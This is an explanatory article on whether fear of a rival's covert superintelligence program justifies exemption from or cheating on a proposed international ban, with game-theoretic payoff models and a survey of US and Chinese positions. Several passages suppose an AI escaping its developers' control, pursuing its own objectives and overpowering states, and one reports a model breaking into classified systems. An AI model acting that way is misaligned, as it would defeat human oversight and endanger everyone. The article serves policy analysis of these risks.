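# Fear of a rival's secret superintelligence program as a reason to exempt oneself from a ban or cheat on it

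## The argument that a rival may be cheating

A superintelligence would be an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies are trying to build one, but nobody has done so yet. A number of scientists and politicians have asked governments for a ban, meaning an international agreement not to develop superintelligence, either permanently or until someone can do it safely. Under any such agreement, as in arms control generally, a government has to ask whether its rivals are complying. If cheating would bring a large enough advantage, the government may decide that complying is too dangerous. It might then demand an exemption for its own military, or sign and continue development in secret.

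People mostly discuss this problem with the United States and China in mind, because most of the leading AI development happens there, but the reasoning applies to any two rivals that could build superintelligence.

### What a ban would forbid

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Supporters of a prohibition came from a wide political range. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists among those who called for one that autumn Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former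 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The Statement did not specify what governments would stop, or how. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) filled in much of the detail. It was written by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims at global membership. Nobody could train an AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that chips perform during training). Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like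 DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much. States would also outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the ban harder to check, while existing AI systems would stay in use.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, so much of their draft concerns inspection and chip tracking. They concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

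### The argument in steps

Put as strongly as possible, the case against complying with a ban like this one runs as follows.

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over all the others.
2. A rival that has signed the ban might build superintelligence in secret anyway.
3. A state with a program of its own would be protected, because it would get there first, or at least close enough behind that the rival could not dominate it.
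4. So it is irrational for a state to comply with the ban.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take over the world. A state with such a lead could dominate every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. The usual explanation of how software could provide this lead starts with AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which such systems produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If that is right, an initial lead of a few months could become enormous, and the leader could use it to develop new weapons or to find and disable the other side's.

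Systems well short of superintelligence provide some evidence in this direction. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, on Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company held back from wide release in April 2026. Rudd confirmed that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Breaking into networks falls far short of disarming a nuclear power, so the remark makes a decisive advantage easier to imagine but doesn't settle whether any AI system could deliver one.

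Much of the argument's force comes from the fact that it can apply even when the rival is not cheating and is unlikely to. Under most treaties, a state that discovers a violation can withdraw and catch up. A state that loses a race to superintelligence might never catch up, so a government could regard even a small chance of cheating as too much (how small depends on how it values the possible outcomes). The government need not be aggressive, either. It may sincerely prefer that nobody build superintelligence and still reason its way toward building it.

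But the conclusion follows from the three premises only if the protection a state gets from its own program outweighs the program's downsides, and there are two big reasons to doubt this.

One risk is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developers' direction and harms everyone, including them. People in the field consider this plausible. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post that Smith (2026) reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Scher and colleagues cite two earlier sources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. In a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such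 as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. These are opinions rather than measurements, and none of them is about a secret government program. Such a program, hurried and closed to outside scrutiny, would likely be more dangerous than average.

The other doubt is that a government that starts a secret program out of fear gives its rival good reason to be afraid and do the same. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. A superintelligence program seems to meet both conditions. Anyone who believes it would bring a decisive strategic advantage already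 believes that attack beats defence. And a program meant purely for protection would use the same chips and researchers as one meant for conquest, and would produce the same machine.

### Exemption or cheating

Suppose a government accepts the argument anyway. It still has to decide how not to comply, and the premises do not settle that.

A government that fears a rival's secret program could openly ask for an exemption, citing that danger as the reason its military or an intelligence service must continue work the treaty forbids to everyone else. Or it could cheat by signing without reservations, shutting down whatever inspectors can see and running a covert project elsewhere. The choice depends on what the program is for. If the aim is deterrence, an open exemption makes more sense, because a program can only deter a rival who knows about it. A government that hopes to win outright, or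 to keep its rival bound by a ban it is breaking itself, has a reason to hide the program.

Either way, the rival can reason through the same four steps. If one military gets an exemption, the other will want one too, and a treaty that exempts both binds only private companies and weaker states. If a government cheats and the rival finds out, the rival learns that its suspicion was correct. It is hard to see why anyone who finds the argument compelling for their own side would expect the other side to be unmoved by it.

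A third possibility is to refuse to sign anything, which is closest to what most people who reason this way have publicly recommended.

### Who holds which position

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no arms control agreement would be stable in a close race, because each side would have so much to gain from breaking out and would fear that the other was about to. He wanted the United States and its allies to get there first and offer China terms from a position of strength. He wrote more than a year before MIRI published its draft, so he was not responding to a detailed inspection scheme.

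Company leaders took up the idea of a race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this and points out that the idea of a race serves the companies that promote it. Their interest is a reason to scrutinize the claim, but it does not make the claim false. Journalists have stated the first premise just as starkly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), American economic and military dominance "will evaporate" if China gains a decisive advantage in AI.

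Officials in 2026 have been more guarded, partly because they were also negotiating. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth*, that he wanted guardrails on AI but also wanted to keep the American advantage, which he called a "competing tension". Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted there would be any AI talks with China if China were ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Commentators outside government go further. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) criticises Anthropic's plan for slowing down AI development.

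None of these people proposes to sign a ban and then break it, though an official who planned to would be unlikely to say so. They defend staying ahead in an open race. They usually worry that China will carry on if America pauses without an agreement, whereas under a ban China would also have stopped, or promised to. Their statements therefore show that powerful people believe the first premise, but are weaker evidence that they believe the second. Distrust of China is common even among people who favour talking to it, as Semafor found when it asked about AI talks after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

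Some replies to the race argument don't address cheating on a ban because they are about safety measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the more important AI becomes, the more it matters that the free world gets it first, but argues that safety measures are too small a burden to affect the result. That may well be true of safety rules, but it doesn't apply to a ban, which would stop the race altogether.

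According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the think tank RAND argues that the United States should preserve its ability to secure a geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence, while also funding now the technology to verify agreements it might later want.

Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, rejects the argument's premise. He writes that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives rather than be tools a government could use against its enemies, and could overpower the security forces of any country, including the one that built them. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues support the same policy with a more cautious argument, that even a 10% chance of extinction is far beyond what governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry.

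Miotti and Aschenbrenner both think that superintelligence could overwhelm any state, but they disagree about whether its builder would control it. If nobody can control such a system, a rival's secret project is still terrifying, but a second project at home offers no protection from it and adds another chance of the same disaster. If the chance of losing control is closer to one in ten, a government that considers foreign domination almost as bad as extinction could still want its own program. The argument for cheating therefore depends heavily on the technical question of how likely a builder is to lose control, and on what each government believes the answer to be.

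It also matters whether both governments are worried. Smith wants Americans to make China "properly scared" of AI, and there are some signs that Chinese officials are becoming scared on their own. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned on 16 November 2026 that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

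### Where the talks stand

No ban on superintelligence exists, and neither the United States nor China has publicly offered one. AI has, however, become a regular subject of meetings between the two governments.

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which ones, he said the standard ones, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). In September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue in Washington on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that this was not a major breakthrough, though analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

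The White House calls that dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The name can therefore wrongly suggest that the dialogue is the right forum for a ban on superintelligence. The Chinese government's version of the same sentence uses "AI Dialogue", and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions side by side.

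Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", a remark that jacquesthibs quotes from NPR's coverage. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention joint guardrails. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent was more specific than either leader. He said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Eight days later neither government had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

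Even if both militaries fully keep such a promise, it restricts how they use AI but leaves them free to build whatever they like. Competition over hardware has also continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi will next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still to settle.

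## When a small chance of cheating justifies cheating

Once a government has decided how good or bad it finds each outcome, it can calculate how small a chance of cheating would justify cheating in return. Take one state that has signed a ban, and treat its rival's behaviour as a fixed probability that nothing the state does can change. That assumption is unrealistic, and dropping it later makes a big difference, but it keeps the sum simple. Four things can happen, and game theorists have standard letters for what each is worth to the state:

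- R, the reward, if both states comply
- T, the temptation, if the state cheats and its rival complies
- S, the sucker's payoff, if the state complies and its rival cheats
- P, the punishment, if both cheat and so race each other in secret

Each letter stands for an average over all the outcomes that could follow. S, for example, includes both the case where the rival comes to dominate the world and the case where its project fails.

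### The critical confidence level

Let p be the probability that the rival complies. Complying is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and cheating is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Complying is better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

On the left, R − T is what the state throws away if it cheats on a rival that was complying all along. On the right, P − S is what it saves by cheating if the rival is cheating too. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the critical confidence level, which is the lowest probability of the rival's compliance at which complying is still the state's best choice:

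p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The formula works only when R is greater than T and P is greater than S. If T is at least as large as R, no level of confidence in the rival is enough to justify complying, because the state loses nothing by cheating even on a rival it trusts completely. Fear is not such a state's real reason for cheating, even if it believes otherwise. If R is greater than T but S is at least as large as P, the state should comply whatever it thinks the rival is doing. This second case follows from Miotti's view that nobody could control a superintelligence.

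### Three sets of payoffs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it too dangerous to run. The payoff table they use to illustrate this matches their text only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff. If it were the row player's, as is usual, a state that complied while its rival cheated would get 2 and the cheat would get 0, so complying would be best even against a cheat. But they write that a state facing a cheat does better to cheat too. With the column player's payoff first, R = 10, T = 2, S = 0 and P = 1. The critical confidence level is then 1/9, or about 11%, so a state with these payoffs should comply even if it thinks the rival is probably cheating.

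That result is very forgiving, and someone who believes in decisive strategic advantage would reject the numbers behind it. They make complying alone (0) only slightly worse than racing (1), and cheating on a compliant rival (2) much worse than both sides complying.

The argument is strongest with payoffs like the following, which such a person might accept, though they are illustrative and nobody has measured them. R stays at 10 and P at 1. T is 9.9, because the government thinks it would lose almost nothing by running a secret program if the rival turned out to be complying. S is −100, because a rival that cheated alone would dominate the government for good. The critical confidence level is now 101/101.1, or 99.9%. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the rival is cheating is therefore enough to justify cheating, and no inspectorate or intelligence service could plausibly rule out a chance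 that small.

Suppose the government also thinks it might lose control of what it builds. R and S stay the same, but T falls to −5 and P to −90, which are again only illustrative values. The critical confidence level drops to 10/25, or 40%.

| Payoffs | R | T | S | P | Critical confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| Extreme stakes | 10 | 9.9 | −100 | 1 | 99.9% |
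| Extreme stakes, lower T only | 10 | −5 | −100 | 1 | 87% |
| Extreme stakes, lower T, race half as bad as domination | 10 | −5 | −100 | −50 | 77% |
| Extreme stakes, lower T, race nearly as bad as domination | 10 | −5 | −100 | −90 | 40% |

The extra rows show how much the 40% depends on a pessimistic view of the race. A government that thinks it has a decent chance of surviving a race would set P higher, and would need to trust its rival more before complying.

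Katzke and Futerman point out that the critical level is always below certainty, so verification does not have to be perfect. This is true whenever R exceeds T, but the level can still be as high as 99.9%. They also write that the level falls as the gap between mutual compliance and mutual racing widens, which holds only if T and S stay fixed. The first two rows of the table have the same gap, from 10 down to 1, but their critical levels are far apart.

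### When no amount of confidence is enough

Those figures all assume that R exceeds T, but some modelers assume the opposite. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause agreed between two AI powers. In the notation used here, which differs from Gan's, R is 2.5, T is 3.2, S is 0.6 and P is 1.0. Without monitoring, each state would cheat no matter how much it trusted the other.

Gan arrives at 3.2 for T by counting survival as worth 1 to each state and full strategic control as worth a further 4, with control split equally while the states remain level. A state that cheats alone gains its rival's half of the control, but it spends more on development and faces a 20% chance of catastrophe, compared with 10% if both comply. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides these values. If a purely defensive government wants only to keep its own half of the control, T falls to 1.6, which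 is below R, and the critical confidence level is about 31%. In this model, then, a state motivated only by fear could comply with fairly modest trust in its rival, and ambition is what makes the treaty unworkable without monitoring.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. R is zero, since nothing changes if nobody builds, and T is a gamble between victory and doom. If doom is k times as bad as victory is good, cheating on a compliant rival is worse than complying once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(k + 1). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Fear of losing to the rival lowers S, which can raise how confident a state must be in its rival's compliance before it complies, but it cannot make a state want to cheat on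 a rival it fully trusts.

One reader of the post objected that the people in charge may value victory very highly, because fast progress could determine whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. The author replied that government decision-makers mostly aren't thinking about life extension yet. That seems right for now, but we can't count on it to stay true.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a sequence of four payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI* to show which beliefs have to change before complying makes sense. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing have in mind: R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 2. First they lower P to 1, because a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit. Cheating is still the better choice, since T is above R. Next they lower T to 3, on the grounds that the winner might not end up dominating anyone. A state that is certain its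 rival will comply is then indifferent between complying and cheating, but a state with any doubt still prefers to cheat. Finally, they raise R to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Complying then becomes the better choice for a state that is more than 33% confident its rival will comply, though they ask readers to put little weight on the numbers beyond their order.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control has to be, relative to the value of winning safely, for a state to prefer a moratorium. In their model, a state that races and wins faces a 15% chance of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, their formulas give two thresholds. Once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a state should pause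 if its rival pauses. At about 8.9 times, it should pause even if its rival races. Between these thresholds, whether it should pause depends on how confident it is that its rival will.

Their moratorium is a pause after which somebody still wins, safely, so it is not exactly the same as a long ban. They also think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as governments take loss of control more seriously. Researchers at RAND have reached similar conclusions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that states tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, and that cooperation is more stable when they do not. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions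 for cooperation.

### Ten per cent against twenty

In Katzke and Futerman's second example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence. It is 90% confident that it can control the system, and accepts a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it compares only the probabilities. Since 10% is less than 20%, a state that cares only about its own survival builds the system.

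The arithmetic depends on an unstated assumption that the American project makes the Chinese threat disappear completely. Suppose that it removes only a fraction f of the threat. The total risk from building is then roughly 10% plus whatever is left of the 20%:

10% + 20% × (1 − f)

This is below 20% only if f is more than one half. If the American project removes less than half of the threat, the United States is safer holding back. (Adding the risks counts twice the cases where both things go wrong. Correcting for that moves the line to 44%.)

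A project could easily remove less than half. The rival might finish first, or the state might build a system that it controls but that cannot stop a rival's uncontrolled one. The example also starts with the United States about to succeed, whereas a state that begins a covert project under a ban has years of work ahead and has to hide it from inspectors.

More generally, a state that considers the two disasters equally bad should build only if

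f × (chance that the rival succeeds) > chance of losing control of its own system

Even if its own project would remove the whole threat, a state with a 10% chance of losing control of that project becomes safer by building only if the rival's chance of success is above 10%. If the rival's chance is 5% or 1%, building makes the state less safe. The example therefore supports racing against a likely threat, but not the claim that a small chance of cheating is enough to justify cheating.

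### Success and provocation

A rival that cheats may still fail, which the calculation so far leaves out. Its covert project could run out of chips, stall, or be discovered in time for others to stop it. In the extreme-stakes case, the state should cheat once the chance of a rival cheating passes 0.1%. If only one covert project in ten would succeed, and a failed one does the other side no harm, the threshold rises tenfold to about 1%. But a suspicious government could easily believe that the chance of cheating is well above 1%. It therefore matters how far a hidden project could get, though at stakes this extreme its odds of success would have to be very low to remove the reason to cheat.

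Building the system might not bring dominance either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state might have to be many steps ahead of its rivals in capability before it could overpower them. Rivals that are falling behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If the system doesn't bring dominance, S is less bad than −100, but T is lower too, because a covert project gives its owner less protection and less power.

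The possibility of provocation weakens the argument more. The calculation held the rival's chance of cheating fixed, but a state that cheats may make its rival more likely to cheat. With the extreme-stakes payoffs and a 0.2% chance that the rival cheats, complying is worth 9.78 on average and cheating is worth 9.88, so the state should cheat. But if the state's own cheating raises the rival's chance of cheating to 1.4%, cheating is worth slightly less than complying.

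Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this kind of effect is likely, partly because a state that races may give its opponent the false impression that mutual restraint was never possible. They warn that belief in a race could be self-fulfilling.

A rival can react to a secret project without knowing that it exists. Anyone who argues for cheating believes that a rational government would respond to a one-in-a-thousand chance that its rival is cheating. If the rival's government reasons the same way, a rumour could be enough to make it respond. What happens when both governments think like this depends on how suspicion spreads, which a single state's calculation cannot show.

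### Tiny chances of vast losses

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss is a normal way to make decisions, and it is why people insure their houses. But it gives strange results when the loss can be as large as you like, because even a far-fetched possibility can then outweigh everything else, as long as its probability is above zero. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an enormous reward, which Pascal has to admit is not quite impossible.

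The argument for cheating is partly like this, but that isn't enough reason to dismiss it. A great power could plausibly cheat on a treaty, and governments routinely spend money guarding against unlikely disasters. A better objection is that the argument applies this reasoning to only one of the two disasters.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the same reasoning to loss of control. Replying to people who set that risk aside as too improbable or too hard to picture, they argue that the stakes make it foolish to ignore the warnings, even if one thinks they are probably unfounded. A government that cannot tolerate a 0.1% chance of a rival's secret project has no good reason to reject this argument.

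The extreme-stakes case leaves out the chance that the state loses control of its own covert project, and including it makes a large difference. Suppose that losing control is as bad as domination, at −100, and that a covert project which stays under control leaves the state as well off as mutual compliance, at 10. If r is the chance of losing control, T equals 10 − 110r. For T to be 9.9, r has to be about 0.09%. So the claim that one chance in a thousand is too much to bear holds only if the state's own hurried, secret project has less than one chance in a thousand of going catastrophically wrong. If r is 10%, the bottom of the range that Dario Amodei gave for a civilizational catastrophe, T is −1. The −5 in the earlier illustration corresponds to an r of about 14%.

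When the losses on both sides are equally vast, only their probabilities affect the comparison, as in the example of 10% against 20%. If a government decides that domination is a million times worse than it had assumed, its case for cheating is no stronger if it thinks the same of losing control.

Some philosophers hold that people should ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. This view does not support the argument either. A government that followed it might well ignore a 0.1% chance that its rival is cheating, but it could not ignore a 10% chance of losing control of its own system.

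### What a defender can reply

A defender of cheating can say that states rank these disasters differently from philosophers. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", whose users thought losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. They write that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state focused on its own survival considers being at an enemy's mercy as bad as extinction. They contrast this with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

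This reply has some force against models that exclude governments that would rather be dead than dominated. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, the loser of a race can do no worse than zero, while losing control imposes a further loss on both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than an adversary's dominance, but they leave this out of their payoffs, which makes their case more cautious.

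Still, the defender has to rank domination as worse than extinction, because the example of 10% against 20% already treats them as equally bad. If the rival has a 1% chance of succeeding and the state has a 10% chance of losing control, domination would have to be ten times as bad as extinction before cheating made sense, even if the state's own project removed the whole threat. It is hard to see how a government could defend this ranking to its citizens, who would survive domination but not extinction, though a dictator who expects to die either way might find that easier.

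Military planners might prefer to ignore the probabilities and prepare for the worst case. With the extreme-stakes payoffs, the worst result is −100 for complying and 1 for cheating, so such a planner would cheat. But the payoff of 1, P, is an average over the ways a secret race could end, and one of those is someone losing control of a superintelligence. If that outcome is counted separately, the worst case is equally bad whether the planner complies or cheats, so comparing worst cases doesn't help the planner choose.

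The defender can still claim that their own side would be careful. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its system safe. This is a serious point in an open race, where the leader has some idea of how far ahead it is. But a state that cheats because it suspects a hidden project doesn't know how far that project has got, so it can't tell whether it has any lead. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require AI capabilities to improve extremely fast, which is also when methods of control are most likely to fail. If they are right, a government cannot consistently treat a rival's superintelligence as a near-certain route to world domination and its own as a safe precaution.

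## How suspicion can break an agreement both states prefer

A government that assigns its rival a single, fixed chance of cheating overlooks the fact that the rival's decision depends on how likely it thinks the first government is to cheat. Each side therefore has to guess what the other expects it to do. This guessing can lead two governments to break a ban they would both rather keep, even if neither has done anything to deserve suspicion.

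### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

Whether suspicion matters depends on which of two easily confused games the states are playing. The games differ only in whether the payoff for cheating on a compliant rival (T) is higher or lower than the payoff when both comply (R).

| Game | Order of payoffs | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both cheat |
| Trust dilemma | R > T ≥ P > S | Both comply, or both cheat |

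An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating whatever its rival does, so both cheat, although both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each state does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is complying or cheating.

The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who chases a passing rabbit gets a small meal but lets the stag escape. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to run off should go for the rabbit too.

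Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) uses both games to explain when states cooperate. Cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited (S is not too low) and gains little by exploiting others (T is low). It is also more likely when mutual cooperation benefits both sides greatly, when mutual non-cooperation harms them, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The decisive strategic advantage that superintelligence might give makes cooperation harder, because it would make being exploited terrible and could make exploiting others very attractive. The danger of losing control of a superintelligence favours cooperation, because it makes cheating less attractive and a race more harmful.

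### The case that a race is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers, including loss of control and war, are large enough to put T below R. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. They see only three ways for an American project to avoid such an attack. China might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely. Or China might hold back because it expects to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave either side time for safety.

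The project could also endanger the country that runs it. Whoever controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies would have a similar advantage over everyone at home, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project could in this way destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

These arguments work better against an open race than against a covert project. A government that cheats on a ban relies on secrecy, and if the project stays hidden, its rival has no target to attack. Concentrated power harms citizens, but the officials who would hold it may not see that as a harm. For a hidden project, the claim that T is below R depends mostly on the risk of losing control.

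Even if the claim is right, rational states can reason their way into an arms race that none of them wants. Katzke and Futerman are therefore too optimistic when they infer that a ban would need little enforcement, and when they suggest that two states might trust each other enough if each could show that it was reliably rational.

### How a small doubt spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out how this can happen. Two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon, and neither can see what the other has chosen. That is a fair description of two governments deciding whether to start covert projects. The payoffs are as follows:

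- 0 for each state if neither builds
- μ − c for a state that builds while its rival does not
- −c for each state if both build
- −d for a state that does not build while its rival does

Here μ is the value of being ahead, d is the harm of being behind, and c is the state's own cost of building. The cost can be money or moral or political reluctance, and for superintelligence it could include the danger of losing control. Each state knows its own cost but only the range of costs its rival might have and how likely each one is.

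If a state thinks its rival will build with probability q, it does better to build when

c < (1 − q)μ + qd

Take some illustrative numbers, which are not from the paper. Being behind costs 100, being ahead is worth only 1, and a state's cost of building is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. Nearly every possible government would then prefer that nobody build. The reasoning goes like this:

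1. A government whose cost is below 1 builds whatever its rival does, because being ahead is worth more to it than building costs. There is a 1.25% chance that the rival has a government like this.
2. A cautious government knows that. Facing a 1.25% chance of being left behind, it should build if its own cost is below about 2.2. This raises the chance that any given government builds to 2.8%.
3. Every government can work out step 2 as well. A 2.8% chance is enough to make a government build if its cost is below about 3.8, so the chance rises to 4.7%.
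4. The same reasoning takes the chance to 7%, then 10%, then 14%. It passes one half at the twelfth step, and at the fifteenth every possible government builds.

The percentages are probabilities about what one rival is like, not counts of countries. All fifteen steps are reasoning that a government can do without any time passing or any incident occurring. If the probability in step 1 were one in a thousand, the chain would have more steps but reach the same conclusion.

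The general result depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the probability that a state's cost is c or less. The condition is that

F(c) × d ≥ c, for every possible cost c

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the game has only one equilibrium, in which both states build for certain, if two conditions hold: any government, however reluctant, would build if it expected every less reluctant government to build, and being ahead is worth something. Both states then end up worse off than if neither had built. If the first condition fails and being ahead is worth little enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments hold back.

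This is the best formal support for the claim that a small chance of cheating is enough to break an agreement. It is stronger in one way than the calculation for a single state, which needed extreme stakes to produce a critical confidence level of 99.9%. In the example, a government with a cost of 40 would tolerate a 39% chance that its rival builds, but it still ends up building because that chance starts at 1.25% and rises above 39%.

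### What stops the spread

The theorem holds only if there is a lot of uncertainty about how reluctant the cautious governments are. Suppose the chance of a government that always builds is still 1.25%, but every other possible government has a cost between 40 and 80. A 1.25% risk makes a government build only if its cost is below 2.2, and no cautious government has a cost that low, so the chain stops at the first step. Baliga and Sjöström likewise note that their multiplier condition fails if each state has a fairly good idea of its rival's cost.

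The chain also requires each state to be unsure of the other's preferences. If everybody knows one state's preferences, and that state is not unusually keen to build, there is an equilibrium in which both it and its rival hold back, unless the rival is one of the few that always build. A government that publicly and believably feared superintelligence could therefore help prevent a race even if it knew little about its rival. Making that fear believable is hard, because governments change and officials have reasons to exaggerate their peaceful intentions.

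Finally, Baliga and Sjöström assume that every government would rather build than be left behind. A government would not have that preference if it accepted Miotti's view that nobody could control a superintelligence.

A surprisingly small share of such governments can change the result. If costs in the example run evenly from 0 to 120 instead of 80, one possible government in six thinks its own project would be worse than being left behind, so it never builds. The chance that a rival builds is then at most 83%. At 83%, governments with a cost above about 84 hold back too, which lowers the chance to 70%, and the process continues until the chance is less than 5%. Here reassurance spreads instead of fear, because each government knows that some others would never build.

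In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give another case in which doubt has to be large before it ruins an agreement. They model two AI firms and suggest that the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China. As long as either firm keeps developing AI, a disaster can happen that ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival finds out only after a delay. Each firm also worries that the other is a "crazy" type that will never stop.

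The result depends on how confident each firm is that its rival is rational:

- With low confidence, both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes.
- With medium confidence, they might both stop at once or both race forever.
- With high confidence, a firm can gain by stopping first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

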